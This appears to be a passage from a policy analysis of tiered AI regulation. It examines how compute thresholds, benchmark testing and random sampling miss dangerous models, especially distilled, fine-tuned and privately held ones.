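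### What slips beneath the first layer

If the first layer is a fixed compute threshold, efficiency gains weaken it as they weaken any other fixed threshold. Dangerous models can then fall below it, and even a perfect test in the second layer would miss them because nobody has to test them. Suppose the first layer stays at 10^26 operations and the second measures the ability that this much compute gives in 2026. By the lower figures in the earlier comparison, the fixed threshold covers 33 new models in 2028 and a ratchet at g = 3 covers 47. The 14 models that only the ratchet covers would have the ability but would not have to be tested. By 2030, there would be 29 such models.

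The first layer's threshold therefore still has to fall, and the regulator still needs an estimate of g. But a mistake does less harm here than in a rule that relies on compute alone. The regulator can set the threshold ten times too low as a precaution, which leads to unnecessary benchmark runs rather than unnecessary audits and security programs. If g is 3, that margin lasts 2.1 years before the threshold is too high.

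Even a lower threshold would miss many distilled models, downloaded models that a small group has fine-tuned, and models whose ability comes from heavy computation during use. A spending condition would also miss them if the developer was a small firm or a volunteer network.

Epoch AI and other outside groups can test any model that is open to the public, which offers a second chance to catch dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. The law could require a full investigation when a model's public score passed a set level, whatever its training compute. A regulator could also test a random sample of models below the threshold. If 10 of 200 such models had a dangerous ability, testing 20 at random would give about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. Finding one would show that the threshold was too high, though most of the dangerous models would remain unidentified.

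Neither method works for models that developers keep private. A large laboratory's private models could come under the first layer through its spending, and auditors inside the firm could test them. A small group that trained a capable private model below the threshold would not have to test it, and the model would have no public score. The regulator would probably learn of the model only after someone had used it.
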